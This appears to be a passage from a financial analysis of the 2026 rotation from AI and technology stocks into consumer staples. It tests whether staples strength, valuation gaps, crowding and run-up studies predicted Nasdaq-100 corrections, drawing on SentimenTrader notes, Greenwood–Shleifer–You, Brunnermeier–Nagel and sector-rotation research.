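Investors had also turned away from AI stocks a year earlier. In the second week of December 2025, Oracle's results and spending plans revived fears that companies were spending too much on AI. *There have been head fakes before, but this time may be different* (Ma, 2025) reports that investors bought materials, industrial, financial and health care shares instead. Jeremy Siegel of the Wharton School said there had been "so many head fakes" that it was hard to be certain, but he thought this rotation had "more legs" because more was casting doubt on AI profits.

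Siegel was right about the largest companies. By early August 2026, the ten biggest US stocks had gained only 3.5% since 29 October 2025, while a broader benchmark had gained 12%, according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Daily Equity & Market Analysis* (2026). He was less right about technology as a whole. Technology stocks worldwide rose 28.4% in the first half of 2026, according to AJ Bell. Much of that gain probably came from companies outside the US top ten, including foreign chipmakers.

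Staples joined the favorites soon after December. By 24 February, XLP was up more than 15% for the year and the S&P 500 only 0.1% (Wang, 2026, *AI jitters are turning discount chains and shampoo makers*). Staples had also become more expensive than technology relative to expected earnings, as they would again in October.

Investors bought staples in February 2026 for reasons partly opposite to those in the autumn. In February many feared that AI would work well enough to replace software companies' products, and a shampoo maker seemed safe from that. In October they feared that AI would not earn back what companies were spending on it. Similar price changes can therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AI, although the reasons overlapped because some investors were already worried about the spending in early 2026.

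Whether February's rally in staples predicted what came next depends on the period measured. The Nasdaq-100 entered a correction on 27 March, so for about a month the rally looked like a good warning. By the end of June, technology stocks had more than made up the loss.

Staples, meanwhile, gave back about half of their gain. XLP was up 18.2% for the year on 6 November, after gaining 10.9% in October, so it must have been up only about 6% at the end of September. Someone who bought it in late February had lost roughly 8% by then. Even after the best month of the toothpaste rally, that buyer was only about 3% ahead.

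### Three corrections in a year

The Nasdaq-100 had three corrections in 2026 and recovered fully from the first two. The dates and sizes of those two come from MarketWatch.

| Peak | Low | Fall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | A few days after 27 March 2026 | 12% | A new peak on 2 June |
| 2 June 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 11% | A record on 6 October |
| 6 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | A little over 20% | A partial recovery by 4 December |

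An investor who sold each time the index fell 10% below its peak would have avoided a further loss of about 2% in March, 1% in July and 11% in November. An investor who stayed out after selling in March or July would have missed a rebound of more than 12%.

The July recovery was also quick. By 10 August, less than two weeks after the low, many more technology stocks had joined the rally and most US indexes were close to their recent highs, Nasdaq Dorsey Wright reported at the time.

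Good days for staples did not show how much longer a correction would last. On 23 June staples rose about 1.7% while chip stocks sank, and the Nasdaq-100 did not reach its low for another five weeks. On 28 July Coca-Cola jumped 5% while Micron and AMD plunged, and the index reached its low the next day.

### Staples usually lead without a crash

Many investors treat strength in staples as a warning for the whole market. In *Consumer staples as a bear market bellwhether*, Kaeppel (2025) tested this for the research firm SentimenTrader with data from October 1988 to July 2025. Kaeppel divided the S&P 500 by the staples sector, dividends included, and compared the ratio with its average over the past 200 days. A ratio below that average meant staples were leading.

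| | S&P 500 leading | Staples leading |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain in the S&P 500 | 777% | 464% |
| Share of periods in which the S&P 500 rose | 46% | 75% |
| Large losses | Only two periods lost as much as 5% | 42% in 2007–2009, 34% in 2000–2002, 16% in 2021–2023 |

The S&P 500 rose in three-quarters of the periods when staples led, but the three major bear markets also occurred mostly in those periods. Both facts are true because bear markets are rare. Kaeppel counted 157 periods when the S&P 500 led. Those periods alternate with the ones when staples led, so there must have been about 157 of each. Only three of the periods when staples led, or 2%, contained a major bear market, so a bear market is only slightly more likely when staples are leading.

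The 2% figure is probably too low for late 2026. Many of the periods were short, because the ratio can cross its average several times in a few weeks, and few can have included a lead as large as October's. If only 30 of them were long enough to compare with 2026 (a hypothetical number), the share would be 10%.

Staples also tend to fall less than other stocks in bear markets. Some of their outperformance therefore appears only after the market has begun to fall, when a warning is less useful.

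High valuations for staples have also come late. Hardika Singh, an economic strategist at Fundstrat Research, told Wang that staples had been more expensive than technology in only three other periods in the previous seven years: the COVID-19 crash, the 2022 bear market and the sell-off after President Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025. She said none of them "were really good times for stocks."

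The earlier periods when technology became cheaper than staples were good times to buy stocks, however. The S&P 500 returned to a record within five months of its COVID-19 low, passed its old record in January 2024 after the 2022 bear market, and set a new record within three months of its April 2025 low. Technology had become cheaper than staples largely because technology stocks had already fallen. These recoveries don't guarantee another, but they are evidence against reading the valuations of October 2026 as a sign that the worst was still to come.

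### SentimenTrader's ten cases

In a note on October 19, 2026, SentimenTrader's analysts were optimistic about staples because the sector's rally had suddenly broadened. The share of its stocks above their 50-day average had risen that month from under 10% to more than two-thirds. The analysts found ten similar earlier cases and wrote that losses "five months out and beyond were extremely rare," as MarketWatch reported. They also warned of a possible dip within a week.

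The study predicts the price of staples, not of AI stocks. If it is right, staples could rise either because investors are moving out of technology stocks or because the whole market is recovering.

Ten cases are also too few to establish a reliable pattern. If staples rose in nine of the ten, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% at the usual 95% confidence level. Shares also rise over most five-month periods. If staples rise in 75% of them (an assumed figure), ten periods picked at random would include at least nine rises 24% of the time.

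The evidence is weaker still because the analysts could have chosen limits other than 10% and two-thirds, or allowed more time between them, and each version would have produced a different list of past cases. As with the search for parallels to 2000, trying more rules makes a lucky match more likely. If five unrelated rules each have a 24% chance of matching by luck, the chance that at least one does is 75%. The analysts need not have done this deliberately, since client notes seldom include rules that give poor results.

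SentimenTrader has in fact published several rules for staples:

- Goepfert (2023), in *Signs of a multi-year turnaround in Consumer Staples*, used a rise from under 5% of stocks to more than 85% within 50 days. Over 70 years, staples had gained about 90% of the time over horizons of two months or more.
- Christians (2024), in *The Consumer Staples sector triggered a thrust signal*, used a 35% jump in a broader measure of participation within five days. Staples were higher a month later 91% of the time.
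- SentimenTrader's *Bull Market Tailwinds with a Fragile Foundation* (2025) treated a reading of under 40% of staples stocks in an uptrend as bullish for the long term.

If a very low number of rising stocks and a sudden increase in that number both count as good signs, staples will look promising much of the time.

The two signals before Goepfert's had also done badly. Staples fell immediately after one, and rose for a while after the other before losing the gain. One of the two, in August 2022, was the only signal in 70 years followed by a loss of more than 10% within a year. A small change in the limits could drop such a case from the list and make the record look almost perfect. Goepfert acknowledged the danger, writing that "history is flooded with the tears of investors" who trusted tiny samples.

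Even when staples rose after a signal, investors may have done better holding something else. Staples rose in 2024, after Goepfert's article, but by much less than the S&P 500. Christians found that staples usually lagged the index over longer periods, and wrote that such signals are rarely informative about defensive sectors. In late 2026, short-term government debt paid about 4% a year, or 1.7% over five months. A 1% gain in staples over those five months would count as a success in the October study, but investors would have earned more from the debt.

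XLP rose about 4% between 20 October and the end of November, a good start to the five months that end in March 2027.

### Had staples become crowded?

A trade is crowded when so many investors have made it that few are left to buy and many may want to sell at once. In February Jim Thorne, chief market strategist at Wellington-Altus Private Wealth, told Wang that staples had become "a crowded, valuation-rich risk" if no recession came. XLP later lost value, which was consistent with his warning.

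The warnings returned in the autumn, along with more advice to buy. On 20 October Goldman Sachs recommended defensive shares in health care and staples in case AI growth slowed (Kauper, 2026, *Goldman Sachs rät zu defensiven Aktien, falls der KI-Boom ins Stocken gerät*). Staples had already gained nearly 9% that month, roughly twice what XLP would add by the end of November, and recommending shares after large gains can lead to a crowded trade.

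By 11 November Alastair Pinder, a global equity strategist at the bank HSBC, considered the move into defensive shares extreme. EconoTimes reports that he thought companies' underlying business was still broadly healthy and noted that Walmart traded at 40 times expected earnings and Nvidia at 13.

Anyone who bought technology shares on this argument was too early. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 4% between 9 November and 4 December, cutting its gain for the year from 8.7% to 4.1%. Pinder could not have foreseen the crisis over Jensen Huang's position at Nvidia, but the fall shows that an already extreme move can go further.

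It is also unclear how crowded staples were. High prices suggest crowding, but fund flows showed no great rush into defensive sectors, and prices in a small sector can rise a long way without one. Investors who hold staples for their dividends may not sell when AI stocks recover. If few holders had bought staples only to avoid technology stocks, a recovery would lead to less selling.

If the trade was crowded, heavy selling of staples could mark a low in AI stocks, because investors who had moved into staples for safety would be selling them to buy technology again. Daily sector figures from 24/7 Wall St. for the last week of November allow a partial test.

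| | Technology | Consumer staples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November, morning | −5.1% | +0.3% |
| 27 November, close | +2.8% | +0.4% |
| 30 November, morning | +0.9% | −1.3% |

On 27 November staples rose, though much less than technology, so technology could recover without a fall in staples. Staples did fall on the morning of the 30th, ten days after the Nasdaq-100's lowest point. If that fall signalled a technology recovery, it came late, and technology shares in the S&P 500 dropped more than 3.8% on 4 December. A few sessions cannot rule out such a signal, but they give little support for it.

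Some investors thought the bet against AI was the more crowded position. The commentator Jordi Visser argued in late November that hedge funds held too few AI shares and would have to buy back in at higher prices if the shares rose. Visser expected the Fed's meeting on 9 December to determine which way prices moved.

### Do steep rises end in crashes?

Another approach is to study what usually happens to an industry after its shares soar, rather than studying staples. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) does this for US industries since 1928. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts.

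The three economists looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They found 40 such cases, and 21 of them were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up:

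| Lead over the market in two years | Chance of a crash in the next two |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

Yet selling after a run-up did not raise returns on average. Greenwood and colleagues found that the 40 industries gained an average of 7% in the following year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, so the other 19 must have gained an average of about 46% for the overall average to be zero. An investor who sold all 40 would have missed those gains as well as avoiding the losses.

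Timing was difficult even in the industries that crashed. Their shares rose another 30% on average after passing the 100-point mark and peaked about half a year later. Precious-metal stocks rose another 107% in the late 1970s.

Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold between mid-2022 and mid-2024, which probably put the American chip industry past the 100-point mark. The study's odds would then have implied a roughly even chance of a crash by mid-2026. Instead, technology shares set new records in 2026, and the fall of about 23% in chip stocks from October to early December was well short of 40%. That outcome is consistent with the study's odds, which imply that nearly half of such run-ups last two years without a crash, but it shows that an investor might wait a long time for one.

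Several features made a crash more likely, including rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares, an accelerating price rise, larger gains among young companies and a rising price-earnings (P/E) ratio for the whole market. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The Nasdaq-100 had become more volatile, and SpaceX and Anthropic had both gone public. But the S&P 500's forward P/E fell during the year, unlike in a typical run-up that ends in a crash.

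Sales growth did not help distinguish American industries that crashed from those that did not, though it had some predictive power in other countries. This weakens the argument that AI stocks were safe because companies were selling more chips every quarter, since fast growth is common even in booms that don't last.

Forty cases are a better basis than the dotcom boom alone, but they are not all independent, because four were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others belonged to the boom of 1929. The economists allowed for this overlap in their statistics and found similar results in other countries between 1985 and 2014. At least five features still predicted returns after they corrected for testing many at once, a correction that few people who study market signals make.

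### What professional investors did in the dotcom boom

Hedge funds are among the investors most likely to recognize a bubble, but most did not bet against the dotcom boom. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to US regulators between 1998 and 2000. Technology stocks made up a larger share of the managers' portfolios than of the market. Their technology exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, six months before prices did.

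The managers were good at reducing their holdings of a technology company before its price collapsed and moving to others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, or 19% a year. They had no such advantage in other industries, so they seem to have understood something particular about the boom.

Avoiding technology stocks during the bubble was dangerous for a fund manager. Tiger Management, which held the least technology of the large managers, was right that prices were too high, but its clients withdrew their money and it closed before the bubble burst. Investors who moved into staples in 1999 could likewise be right about technology and still lose for a year.

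The managers' reports covered only shares they owned, not bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns. These showed that such bets had not cancelled out the technology holdings. The funds could hardly have stopped the boom by themselves. At the end of 1999 the managers held about $50 billion of US stocks, while Nasdaq companies were worth more than $5 trillion.

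*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that institutions as a group sold technology shares heavily in March 2000, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought even faster. October 2026 was a little like this, with investors putting money into technology funds as prices fell while hedge funds sold stocks in general. But people often buy after a fall, even when prices soon recover, so the resemblance is weak evidence that October's peak was final. The hedge funds also began buying again in late November.

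### Does switching sectors with the economy pay?

Many investment guides recommend particular sectors for each stage of the business cycle, the economy's alternation between growth and recession. On 25 November, Zaccardi (2026) applied this idea in *Where Are We on the S&P 500 Sector Rotation Roadmap?* and took the strength of health care, utilities and staples as a sign that the expansion was in its late stage.

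The standard sector rotation strategy has a poor record. In *The myth of business cycle sector rotation*, Molchanov and Stangl tested it on 49 industries over 15 business cycles between 1948 and 2022. They split each expansion into three stages and each recession into two, then assumed that an investor knew exactly when each stage would begin and always held the recommended industries.

Even with this impossible foresight, an investor would have earned only 0.16% a month more than the risk justified (about 1.9% a year), before trading costs. The same investor could have done slightly better, at 0.18% a month, by simply owning the whole market except in the first half of each recession. Real investors also learn the dates late. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier.

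Molchanov and Stangl then checked whether the guides had picked the wrong industries by looking for any industry that did well in any stage of the business cycle. They found about as many successes as chance would produce. This counts against Zaccardi's method, because investors cannot infer the stage of the cycle from the leading sectors if sectors do not reliably follow the cycle.

In *Does History Repeat Itself?*, Chava, Hsu and Zeng (2016) reported a more favorable result with a different rule. At the end of each year, they checked whether industrial production was above or below its long-term trend. They then ranked industries by their Sharpe ratio (the return above that of short-term government debt, divided by how much that excess return varies), using only past years when production was on the same side of the trend. The strategy bought the top tenth of industries and bet against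 the bottom tenth. It earned an average of 8.45% a year from 1985 to 2014.

The two findings can both be right. The standard guides fix the industries in advance and only buy shares, while Chava and colleagues let past results choose the industries and also profited from falling share prices. They used only information available at the time, which makes their result more credible than one from a rule fitted to the whole period. But the result comes from a working draft with 30 years of trading results, and the pattern may not have lasted once other investors knew about it.

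Their data do support owning food companies in a weak economy. In years that began with industrial production below its trend, food had the highest Sharpe ratio of any industry, 0.71, and coal the lowest, 0.11. But the signal for buying food companies is weak production, not recent share prices, so a rally in staples would not by itself be a reason to buy them.
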